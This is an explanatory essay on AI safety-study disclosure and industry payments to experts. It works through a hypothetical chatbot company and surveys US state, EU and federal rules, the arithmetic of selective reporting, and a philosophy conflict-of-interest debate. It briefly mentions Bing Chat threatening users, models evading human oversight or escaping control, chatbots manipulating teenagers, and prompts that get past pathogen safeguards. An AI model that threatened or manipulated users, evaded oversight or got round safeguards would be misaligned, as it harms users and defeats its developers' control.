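# Public disclosure of AI companies' safety studies and of their payments to researchers and medical experts

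## What would be disclosed, and what AI law requires now

AI companies study the harms of their own products. They also pay or equip many of the academics, outside evaluators and doctors who speak about those harms in public. Apart from a few narrow legal duties, the companies choose which studies to publish, and the public often learns of the payments only if someone volunteers the information. Drug makers once had the same freedom, but they now enter clinical trials in public registries, and in the United States they disclose their payments to doctors in a public register called Open Payments. Whether the law should put AI companies under similar rules depends partly on how often companies hold back bad results, how far money changes research, and whether anyone could draft a rule that companies would obey, all of which are disputed.

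Fernhill, a hypothetical company, makes a chatbot that is popular with teenagers. It has run five studies of how the chatbot affects their mood and has published two, both reassuring. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the other three found harm, found nothing, or collapsed because too few teenagers filled in the questionnaires. Fernhill also pays a monthly fee to each of two psychiatrists, who advise it on product design and give interviews to the press about teenagers and AI. One of them also runs a university laboratory, to which Fernhill gives free computing and anonymised chats that no other researcher can see.

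### Safety studies and the documents that resemble them

Each of Fernhill's five projects is a safety study, meaning a planned investigation, by or for a company, of whether its AI system causes or could cause harm, together with its data and results. This definition excludes support complaints and engineers' hunches, which are not planned investigations, and includes work that the company commissions from a contractor or a university. It includes the data because a statement that Fernhill found no cause for concern would not let a reader check how many teenagers took part, what the researchers measured, or which outcomes they dropped.

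Selective reporting means publishing some results and not others depending on what they show. Fernhill did this if it held back the three studies because of what they found, but not if all three failed for lack of participants. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

AI companies also produce several documents that people easily mistake for safety studies. A safety framework is a company's published statement of how it will test for and manage serious risks. Fernhill could publish an excellent one without ever releasing a result. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, does contain findings, but only in summary and only from the tests the developer chose to report. Companies use incident reports to notify an authority of particular events, such as a theft of the model or a death. Some harms never produce such an event. If heavy users of the chatbot grew slightly gloomier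 each month, a study might detect the change, but there would be no single event to report.

### Ties, conflicts and bias

A financial tie is employment, shares, fees, grants, travel or in-kind support that links a person or institution to a company. In-kind support is help other than money, such as free computing, early access to a model or private data. It is easy to overlook, and it may matter more to some researchers than the fee. The psychiatrist with the laboratory could earn consulting income elsewhere, but only Fernhill can give her Fernhill's chats. Some of these links are also disclosable ties, which means a journal's rules or a law require someone to declare them. Her journal may require her to declare the computing when she publishes a paper, but its rules don't apply when she speaks on television.

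An expert has a tie to a company if the company has given them money or help. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest could sway professional judgement, whether or not it does. Both psychiatrists have a conflict when they talk about chatbots and teenagers, but when they talk about dementia, their tie hardly bears on the subject. Bias means that their judgement has actually shifted, which a payment alone cannot prove. Fernhill may have hired two people who already thought well of chatbots, or two sceptics whose minds it has not changed. From a public list of payments, viewers could learn that the conflict exists and decide how much to discount the opinion.

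Disclosure also has two forms. Public disclosure is release to anyone, while confidential disclosure is release only to a regulator, auditor or evaluator bound to secrecy. If Fernhill gave all five studies to a government office in confidence, parents, journalists and rival researchers would know no more than before. Much of existing AI law relies on confidential disclosure.

### The law in December 2026

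None of the measures below requires an AI company to publish a safety study in full or creates a public record of what AI companies pay researchers or doctors. The measures differ mainly in how much officials learn about a company's risk testing and how much of that information becomes public.

| Measure and status | Who must file | What they file | Who may read it | Underlying studies? | Payments to researchers or doctors? |
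|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General US federal duty: none exists | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | No | No |
| California SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026 | Companies training the largest models; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Public: framework and model report. State emergency office: the rest | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No |
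| New York RAISE Act: takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | Public: framework, model report, list of filers. State office: the rest | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No |
| Illinois SB 315: takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties a year later | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Public: also an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No, though auditors may hold no financial interest in the developer |
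| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers of models above a lower size threshold | Framework, detailed model report, incident reports | European AI Office; public summaries only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Analysis goes to the AI Office | No |
| US securities law: in force | Listed companies | Annual reports and reports of important events | Anyone | No, though a finding may force a warning to investors | No specific item |
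| White House Accord: voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Announced steps: safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls | No publication step among the announced deadlines | Not among the announced steps | Not among the announced steps |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094): a bill, introduced March 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Information on training and testing | Public | For the Federal Trade Commission to settle | Not among the reported terms |

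In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no single federal statute aimed at the developers of highly capable AI, and no broad federal duty to disclose alarming behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that finds such behaviour in testing may not have to disclose it to the public if there has been no data breach, effect on investors or injury to consumers.

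General law covers part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product by concealing dangers it knows about. Fernhill would risk FTC action if it advertised the chatbot as good for teenagers' wellbeing while an unpublished study suggested the opposite. But if Fernhill made no claims about mood or safety, the FTC would have much less basis for using this power, and the company could keep the three studies unpublished.

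### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first among the states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024 and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 followed, and a California Assembly committee analysis called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) left open the possibility of later laws on smaller developers, whose models might eventually pose catastrophic risks too.

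Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments, which also gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules.

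Both laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. Both laws concern catastrophic risk, narrowly defined. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the risk must be of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

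Fernhill's studies fall outside these laws. If Fernhill built its chatbot on a model licensed from another company, it is probably not a frontier developer. If it trained a huge model of its own, it would have to file, but low mood among a million teenagers is not a single incident with fifty casualties, and it is not caused in any of the ways the laws list. New York also has a newer law about chatbots and minors, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, it lists twelve kinds of unsafe chatbot feature and forbids operators to provide them to minors or to anyone whose age the operator has not verified. The ban covers product design, so a company could comply with it and still keep its research private.

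Suppose instead that Fernhill were a large frontier developer and had run five studies of whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. Section 1421 of New York's General Business Law, *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require it to publish a framework describing, among other things, the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, its use of third parties to assess risk, and how it reviews its assessments before deciding to release a model. With each new or substantially modified model, it would also have to publish a transparency report. The report would give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. It would also summarize the company's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing all this information would meet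 the reporting requirement.

The public would probably see a few paragraphs about the five pathogen studies. Section 1421 calls for "summaries" and sets no minimum for what a summary must contain, such as the number of trials, the method or the raw scores. It also covers only assessments the developer conducted under its own framework. The developer writes that framework, within the list of topics the legislature set, so it has considerable control over which studies count. An exploratory project might never enter the report. Fernhill could also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it described and justified the redactions as far as those concerns allow and kept the full version for five years.

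A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a check on all this. A summary that reported two reassuring pathogen studies and left out three alarming ones might well violate it. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and an outsider who has never seen the three omitted studies would find it hard to complain.

Other material goes only to officials. Section 1422 (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. A large developer must also send, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Both the incident reports and the summaries are exempt from New York's public-records law. From 2028 the state office will write an annual report for the governor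 and legislative leaders with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. The office may also pass the confidential reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry them securely between states, which would let more officials, but not the public, read them.

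The New York law requires a large developer to disclose only its owners' financial interests. Section 1428, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the developer to file a statement of its names, offices, contacts and major owners. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more; for a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement would not include a psychiatrist who receives a monthly fee from the developer or a laboratory that receives free computing. The developer's transparency report would describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in testing a model, but it need not include what the developer paid them.

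New York's new state office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither step changed what a company must publish. The office could change that later, since section 1429, the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), allows it to consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The section gives modest examples, such as information after an incident, but does not limit the office to them. Requiring fuller publication of catastrophic-risk studies seems a plausible use of this power. Requiring disclosure of payments to doctors, or of studies of teenagers' mood, would be much harder to justify under an act about catastrophes.

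California's requirements are close to New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and keeps a comparison of these laws, reads New York's law as requiring a more detailed framework. On either reading, companies do not have to publish the studies themselves. The states differ more clearly in their deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows fifteen days for most reports, which go to its Office of Emergency Services. California also protects some of the people who know what the unpublished studies contain. Staff who assess or manage risk may report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger without retaliation, and any employee in the state may report a suspected breach of a statute to the authorities.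 A Fernhill researcher worried about the three mood studies would have trouble using either protection, since the danger is not catastrophic and keeping a study private is not, in itself, a breach.

Illinois goes further than the other two states. From 2028, according to METR, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the findings and post a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote and followed its framework and published the required reports, but does not judge whether the models are safe. Still, the audit rule is the closest any of the three state laws comes to regulating financial ties. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, its fee may not depend on what it finds, and its report must describe its procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Illinois legislators evidently thought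 that money could bias an assessment, but their rule covers only auditors and leaves out the academics and doctors whom the same company might be paying.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more developers because its usual threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test like the one in the state laws. A Code of Practice sets out the details, and companies may sign it as a way of complying with the act. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies.

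European officials receive more information than American ones. Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the European AI Office a report that describes how the model works, analyzes each serious risk, explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and describes any role independent evaluators played. This report is much closer in substance to a safety study than a paragraph in a system card is. But the public has a weaker right to information than in California. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework or its model report only "if and insofar as" that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it may redact the summary.

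The Code's list of risks is also a little wider, covering harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A chatbot that played on teenagers' feelings to keep them talking might conceivably qualify, if the model behind it were large enough. Serious harm to a person's health is also a reportable incident, with a deadline of fifteen days, or ten if someone dies. The death of one Fernhill user, or serious harm to their health, could therefore lead to a report to the AI Office. The report would be about that user and would go to officials, though its analysis of causes might mention the three unpublished studies.

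### Securities law

Companies listed on a US stock exchange have separate duties to investors. They must file annual reports and report certain important events within four business days, including any "material" cybersecurity incident. Courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. For uncertain events, they weigh the probability against the size of the effect. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, October 2025) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were private and so did not have to file these reports. Anthropic now does, because it went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026).

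Suppose Fernhill is also a listed company, and one of its unpublished studies links heavy use to low mood. If heavy users bring in most of the revenue, and the obvious remedy is to cut their hours, a reasonable investor would want to know. Fernhill might then have to warn of the risk in its public annual report, but it would not have to attach the study. If heavy users were a small part of the business, Fernhill might not have to disclose even a serious finding about them, because the test concerns the company's value. The psychiatrists' fees would almost certainly be too small to matter to investors.

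Filings so far suggest that companies disclose little about harm this way. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 event reports that mentioned AI, filed between November 2022 and September 2025, and found that they almost exclusively concerned commercial activity such as licensing deals and computing contracts. Annual reports mentioned the risks of AI more often, but mostly in boilerplate. Few of those companies were AI developers, so their filings are only a rough guide to what Anthropic will file. Strauss and colleagues proposed a dedicated category for AI incidents, modelled on the one for cybersecurity. Even that category would cover only events that affect investors, so a worrying study with no commercial consequence would remain private.

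### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported the first deadlines in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might see a company's unpublished studies, depending on the terms of the engagement. Whether anyone else learns of them will depend on what the auditors may publish, which the announced deadlines do not settle.

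Several proposals in Washington would go further. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and a Senate proposal under which the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a company is taking precautions against harm. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models.

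The bill closest to the subject is the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in March 2026. It would direct the FTC, with other agencies, to set rules on what developers of the largest models must tell the public about training and testing. Its lead sponsor, Don Beyer, told Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that companies would not have to give away their "secret sauce", but that people should have some insight into how they train and test their models. The trade group TechNet expressed general support for federal transparency rules. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thought the bill was more about opening new avenues for lawsuits than about transparency.

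Mental Health America, a nonprofit, is among the bill's supporters. The FTC could in principle extend a rule on testing to cover a chatbot's effect on mood. It would have to decide whether "testing" means only the checks a developer runs before release or also the studies it runs on its users afterwards, such as Fernhill's five.

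## The case for compulsory public disclosure

People who want the law to make AI companies publish their safety studies argue that Fernhill knows more than anyone else about what its chatbot does to teenagers, and gains if the public sees only the reassuring results. They add that outsiders cannot correct for results they don't know exist, and that while publication is voluntary, Fernhill decides which results they see. If all of this is right, the public will get an accurate picture only when someone other than Fernhill decides what is published. The case for publishing financial ties is separate, and a person could accept either case without the other.

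### What the company knows and what it gains

A company knows more than outsiders mostly because it has its users' chats. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, announced a test of how 77 variants of AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations, using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude to make them realistic. They also needed privileged access from those two companies and Google DeepMind to study how consumer apps differ from the versions that outsiders usually test. They found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Even with this help, the test could not show whether real people get worse over months of use, because it measured what chatbots say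 to simulated people.

Researchers without such help have less to work with. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review, was based on news stories. The researchers counted at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. They cautioned that the accounts of emotional dependence came from journalists and families, and that nobody had measured the dependence with a validated test.

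Still, a company can hold the data without examining it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. So the claim that the company knows most could be false for some harms. A university team that followed two thousand teenagers for a year might learn more about their mood than a company that never asked them about it.

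It is easier to believe that the company gains by reporting selectively. A reassuring study helps Fernhill sell its chatbot to schools and parents, while a worrying one exposes it to lawsuits and regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example from February 2023, when Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant and users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, though other developers could have learned from one. The paper also quotes common legal advice that companies should not put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later read the document to a jury.

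An incentive to withhold bad results does not prove that a company withholds them. Tobacco and drug companies have done so, but a company may instead publish because it fears a leak more than the finding itself, or because its researchers insist on publishing. Evidence could in principle show how often AI companies withhold bad results.

### How honest studies can add up to a false picture

Selective reporting can mislead people even if every published study is accurate. Suppose that heavy use of Fernhill's chatbot lowers teenagers' mood by 0.20 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much teenagers' scores on a mood questionnaire vary. A fall of 0.20 would move a teenager from the middle of the range to a point where about 58% of other teenagers are happier. That is a small change for one teenager, but it would be a serious public health problem across millions.

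No single study will find exactly 0.20, because each one includes a limited number of teenagers, and some samples will by chance contain more gloomy heavy users than others. The standard error is the typical size of the resulting error. If it is also 0.20, about two thirds of studies will produce an estimate between 0.00 and 0.40, and about one in six will produce one below zero, which would seem to show that the chatbot improves mood. If Fernhill published all of the studies, the errors in each direction would cancel out and the average would settle at 0.20.

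Now suppose Fernhill publishes only the estimates below 0.20. Because the estimates form a symmetrical bell curve around the true value, this is the lower half of them. The average of the lower half of a bell curve lies about 0.80 standard errors below its centre. (The exact figure is the square root of 2/π, or 0.798.) The expected published estimate is therefore

0.20 − (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04.

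The published studies would show readers a fifth of the real harm, and nearly a third of them would show a benefit. No one at Fernhill would have falsified a number, and a reviewer who checked any one of the papers would find nothing wrong with it.

More research of the same kind makes matters worse. If Fernhill published ten such studies and an outsider pooled them in the usual way, the result would be about 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.12. That range excludes the true value, so the outsider would conclude, with some confidence, that the harm was smaller than it is.

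The outsider cannot correct for this from the published record alone, because a company that published every study of a chatbot with a true effect of 0.04 would produce the same average. With dozens of studies, a statistician might notice that the results stop abruptly at 0.20 and suspect that some were missing, but Fernhill's two are too few to show a pattern. Knowing that Fernhill had started five studies would help a good deal even without the other three results, since the outsider would know how many were missing.

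The size of the distortion depends on the assumptions. If Fernhill published every welcome result and half of the unwelcome ones, the expected average would be about 0.15, which is much closer to the truth. Larger studies would also reduce the distortion. With a standard error of 0.05, even strict selection would bring the average down only to 0.16. AI companies have enough users to run very large studies. Chance would barely affect the results of a study of a million people, so selecting lucky results would achieve little. A company that wanted a reassuring record would have to leave a whole study unpublished or report only the outcomes that looked good. Whether companies select results, and how strictly, is open to dispute, but the arithmetic is not.

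### Taking the choice away from the company

When publication is voluntary, companies decide what to publish, and they benefit from having that choice. This is true almost by definition, but evidence could show that companies choose well anyway because staff, customers, insurers or rivals punish them for silence. Someone who believed that could accept every other step of the argument and still see no need for a law.

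Companies might respond to a duty to publish by running fewer studies, since Fernhill, for example, cannot be forced to reveal a finding it never made. Casper and colleagues address this by calling for a duty to investigate as well as to report. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They argue that weak evidence about AI's risks can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces that evidence.

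Casper and his co-authors list fifteen such measures. Those concerning safety studies would require a developer to assess the risks of its most advanced systems and report on them, have an independent party do the same and describe its access, methods and findings, and report periodically on the systems' effects after release. Government authorities would get the full documents, and the public would get redacted versions. Casper and his co-authors answer the objection that this would burden companies by saying that the largest developers had already promised to do much of it. They answer the objection that the information would lead to stricter laws later by saying that this would happen only if policymakers found it persuasive, and that informing such decisions is the purpose of evidence. How much the public learned would depend heavily on the redactions, as it does under New York's law.

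Psychiatrists have asked for something similar, using drug regulation as their model. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), Allen Frances, an emeritus professor at Duke University, and his co-author Ramos called for stress tests before release and "continuous surveillance, monitoring, and public reporting of adverse effects" afterwards. A week later, in the same publication's *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (2025), Frances and two other emeritus or senior professors of psychiatry called for "full reporting of hallucinations and adverse consequences". Frances and Ramos had searched journals, news media and technology journalism, and knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. They said companies neither watch carefully for such harms nor report them openly. They could observe the lack of open reporting, but outsiders cannot tell whether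 a company never looked for harm or looked and kept quiet, which is a large part of the argument for a law.

Other medical proposals focus more on reporting harmful events than on publishing studies. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* proposes a public register where health professionals, users and relatives could report harm from a chatbot, as they can for drugs, and an independent research fund that technology companies might contribute to. In letters to three congressional caucuses in April 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked for mandatory safety monitoring and adverse event reporting, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*. The AMA also wanted stronger scrutiny of tools used by children and adolescents, according to Medical Economics. Like the incident reports that existing laws require,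 these measures would probably miss a gradual decline in mood, so they can't replace publishing the studies. Stanford researchers who studied people drawn into delusions by long chatbot conversations recommend, among other measures, reporting requirements for performance evaluations, which would be closer to publishing the studies.

### Why readers would want to know about ties

If Fernhill published all five studies, few parents would open the data. Most would rely on what a psychiatrist said about it on television. The argument for publishing ties is that parents cannot sensibly decide how far to believe her without knowing that Fernhill pays her. The same argument applies to readers of research papers, because a paper does not reveal every choice its authors made. Virginia Sharpe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, said in its *Journal editors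 urged to disclose conflicts of interest* that strong journal policies help give readers "all the information they need to interpret scientists' statements". One of CSPI's examples, taken from the New York Times, was a review of treatments for mood disorders whose author had not disclosed his patent on a treatment he reviewed favourably.

Casper and colleagues found undisclosed industry ties in an article on AI policy. The article argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence of AI's risks before committing themselves to strong policies. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and the co-founders of several AI companies, had industry affiliations that it did not mention. The article later added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations", without naming them. The affiliations were easy to look up, but a policymaker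 would have had to think of checking.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that a supposedly independent AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after the investigation. A register that listed only payments from AI companies would not have shown these ties to donors.

One argument for disclosing payments is that experts with ties to a company reach favourable conclusions more often than experts without them, so knowing about a tie helps an audience judge how much an opinion is worth. This holds whether or not the money changed anyone's mind. If the two groups were in fact equally reliable, the audience would learn nothing useful from disclosure and might dismiss good work. The argument also assumes that people who learn of a tie discount the opinion by about the right amount,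 which experiments can test. Some supporters would want disclosure whatever the evidence showed, because they think an audience has a right to know who is paying.

### The philosophers' open letter

In the summer of 2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine and Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego, applied this reasoning to their own discipline. O'Connor told *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the previous five years (UC Irvine, *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). AI companies hire philosophers as employees and consultants, and fund their laboratories and fellowships.

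In their open letter, O'Connor and Callender ask every philosophy journal to make authors disclose potential conflicts of interest that would reasonably appear to relate to their research. They do not propose a law. Their list of conflicts is quoted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*. The financial conflicts are paid employment or consultancy, research or grant funding, and personal investments in relevant companies. The non-financial ones are current or former professional affiliations, unpaid writing or consulting, in-kind access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. Under this policy, Fernhill's psychiatrist would have to declare her fee, her free computing and her access to the chats if she wrote a philosophy paper on chatbots.

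Xu (2026), in *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*, a Chinese news report, describes the proposals in the philosophers' letter. Journals would give authors a standard checklist and publish the answers with the paper. They would also add disclosures to papers already in print and set a policy for authors who fail to disclose, with corrections or retractions where necessary. By 12 July the letter had more than 200 signatures, including that of the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. Disclosure rules vary between journals, a known weakness that a shared checklist would address. Times Higher Education's *Force researchers to declare tobacco funding, scholars say* describes nine papers by authors funded by a foundation that Philip Morris paid for. Only one explicitly named the tobacco company as the ultimate source of the money.

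In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender explain why they worry about conflicts of interest even in philosophy, which consists largely of arguments that readers can check for themselves. A company can influence a field without corrupting anyone, by funding people whose questions already suit it. For example, research on the spread of misinformation may focus on social media users rather than the platforms. Each paper may be sound even as the literature as a whole drifts towards questions that suit the company. The effect is the same as in the Fernhill calculation, except that the selection is among researchers rather than results.

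They also write that norms of disclosure in philosophy are "basically non-existent", which is a little too strong. Philosophy of Science's *Publishing ethics* requires all authors to declare competing interests. Philosophy and the Mind Sciences' *Publication Ethics* extends the duty to editors and reviewers, and suggests they ask themselves whether an undeclared arrangement would embarrass them if it came out.

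### Kumar's objection

In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Victor Kumar (2026) supports disclosure but thinks the letter is misdirected. He grants that a philosopher with industry funding might give weak objections plenty of space and dismiss strong ones in a sentence, and that readers could not easily tell. He would require authors to declare industry funding. He would drop the rule on personal relationships, which he thinks covers too many people, and the retroactive disclosures, which would impose a norm that did not exist when the authors submitted their papers. He thinks a correction may be enough when authors fail to disclose.

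Kumar's larger objection is that the conflicts are real but insignificant. Most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, he argues, partly because of professional incentives. Journals are more likely to accept a paper that finds a problem with the technology, and funders pay for research on ethical problems. Academics also have their own grievances, since chatbots have disrupted their teaching and may threaten their status. In his view, a few enthusiasts with industry money therefore make the literature slightly less one-sided. Kumar thinks the letter's reasoning applies more strongly to the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities and decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. (He discloses that a research consortium and the John Templeton Foundation funded his own essay.) By contrast, Ciurria (2025) argues in *UnKoch My Philosophy Department* that projects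 funded by the Koch Foundation show a right-wing bias.

In the discussion under O'Connor and Callender's post, Callender replied that industry-funded work can do damage even when it is a small minority of the research. Public and non-profit bodies paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, and a handful of scientists had a massive effect on climate change denial, because companies could use favorable papers in congressional hearings and the press. Kumar answered that professional and social incentives distort philosophy more than industry does, and in the opposite direction, which made the call for disclosure "correct but misleading".

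Callender and Kumar may both be right, because they address different questions. Callender is writing about influence outside the discipline, where one favourable paper by a respected professor can be enough. Kumar is complaining about the balance inside it, and he offers his experience of the field and a list of critical topics, without a count of papers. A count would be possible, but it would not settle whether disclosure is needed, because someone reading a single paper wants to know about that author's ties, however the rest of the literature leans. Kumar also says that declaring a progressive funder to academic colleagues is like telling the choir that the church pays you. That is harder to answer, because disclosure helps only readers who are inclined to trust a paper less once they know who funded it.

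Kumar also fears that disclosure would lead to stronger measures, and asks why anyone who thinks AI companies resemble tobacco companies would stop at transparency. O'Connor and Callender had called disclosure an easy first step, "though likely not the last", and Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, asked whether they wanted journals to refuse industry-funded papers. Callender replied that they were advocating "transparency, not disassociation", though he personally thought disassociation was warranted in special cases such as tobacco and public health. He also saw room for safeguards between transparency and disassociation, such as the special review that tobacco money triggers at the University of California. His reply answers Greco's question about what he and O'Connor want, but it doesn't resolve Kumar's concern, because some of the other signatories may want more.

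### Lin's objection

Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry connections who signed the letter, worries about the burden and scope of disclosure. It is unclear, for example, whether speakers should declare a tie when an AI conference pays only for their travel. Lin said he could not possibly work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over twenty years. He added that if people must disclose commitments because these can distort reasoning, the same reason applies to religion, politics and voting records, and he asked where disclosure would stop. Charles Foster had already extended this reasoning on an Oxford ethics blog, writing that everything about an ethicist's life raises a potential conflict, so journals should demand a declaration with every ethics paper.

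O'Connor replied that inconvenience is a poor reason to leave industry influence hidden. She argued that companies differ from churches and political parties because a company that enters academia is often protecting a dangerous product. She also said that typical policies clearly cover travel and that professors in California must already disclose it. Lin disagreed, saying that as he understood the rules, most California professors need not report such trips unless they make decisions for the university or the trip is part of a research grant. He also noted that neither Science nor Nature mentions travel in its policy. Science does, however, ask for relevant personal beliefs, which suggests that the distinction between industry and other influences is less clear than O'Connor made it.

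Callender conceded more, pointing out that free trips were among the most famous perks that drug companies gave doctors. But he saw no fixed line, and expected each field to keep adjusting its rules as the drawbacks and benefits changed. He would count the ticket as a perk if AI ethics conferences were all lavish, held in Hawaii and open only to people who never advocated regulation. Lin suggested that journals start with what the law or the discipline's norms already require and add to it later. He also asked why the rule should not cover reviewers and editors, who have more power than authors over what gets published.

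Another participant, J. P. Loo, proposed that each scholar keep a running register of interests and refer readers to it, so that authors would not have to reconstruct old trips for every submission. Viewers who saw Fernhill's psychiatrist on television, where journals' rules don't apply, could also consult her register. But she would fill it in herself, and nobody could check her entries against the company's unless a law required Fernhill to report the same payments.

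## The case for confidential or voluntary disclosure

Some people who want Fernhill's studies checked would have the company give them to a regulator or an outside evaluator who must keep them secret. Others would let the company decide whether to publish, because they expect that companies would stop looking for bad results if they had to publish them.

### What secrecy could protect

The case for secrecy is easiest to make for a study that would help an attacker. Suppose an AI company, Fernhill, tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen and finds forty prompts that get past its safeguards. Publishing the study's data would give attackers those prompts. If Fernhill published the study without them, outsiders could not check it, and attackers would still learn that the safeguards fail. An evaluator bound by confidentiality could try the prompts, then try them again after Fernhill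 said it had fixed the problem.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for confidentiality: some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. There is also a safety argument for the commercial reason, though it may sound self-serving. A study of how much AI speeds up a company's research may reveal how the company achieved the speedup, and anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast has a reason to keep that from other developers.

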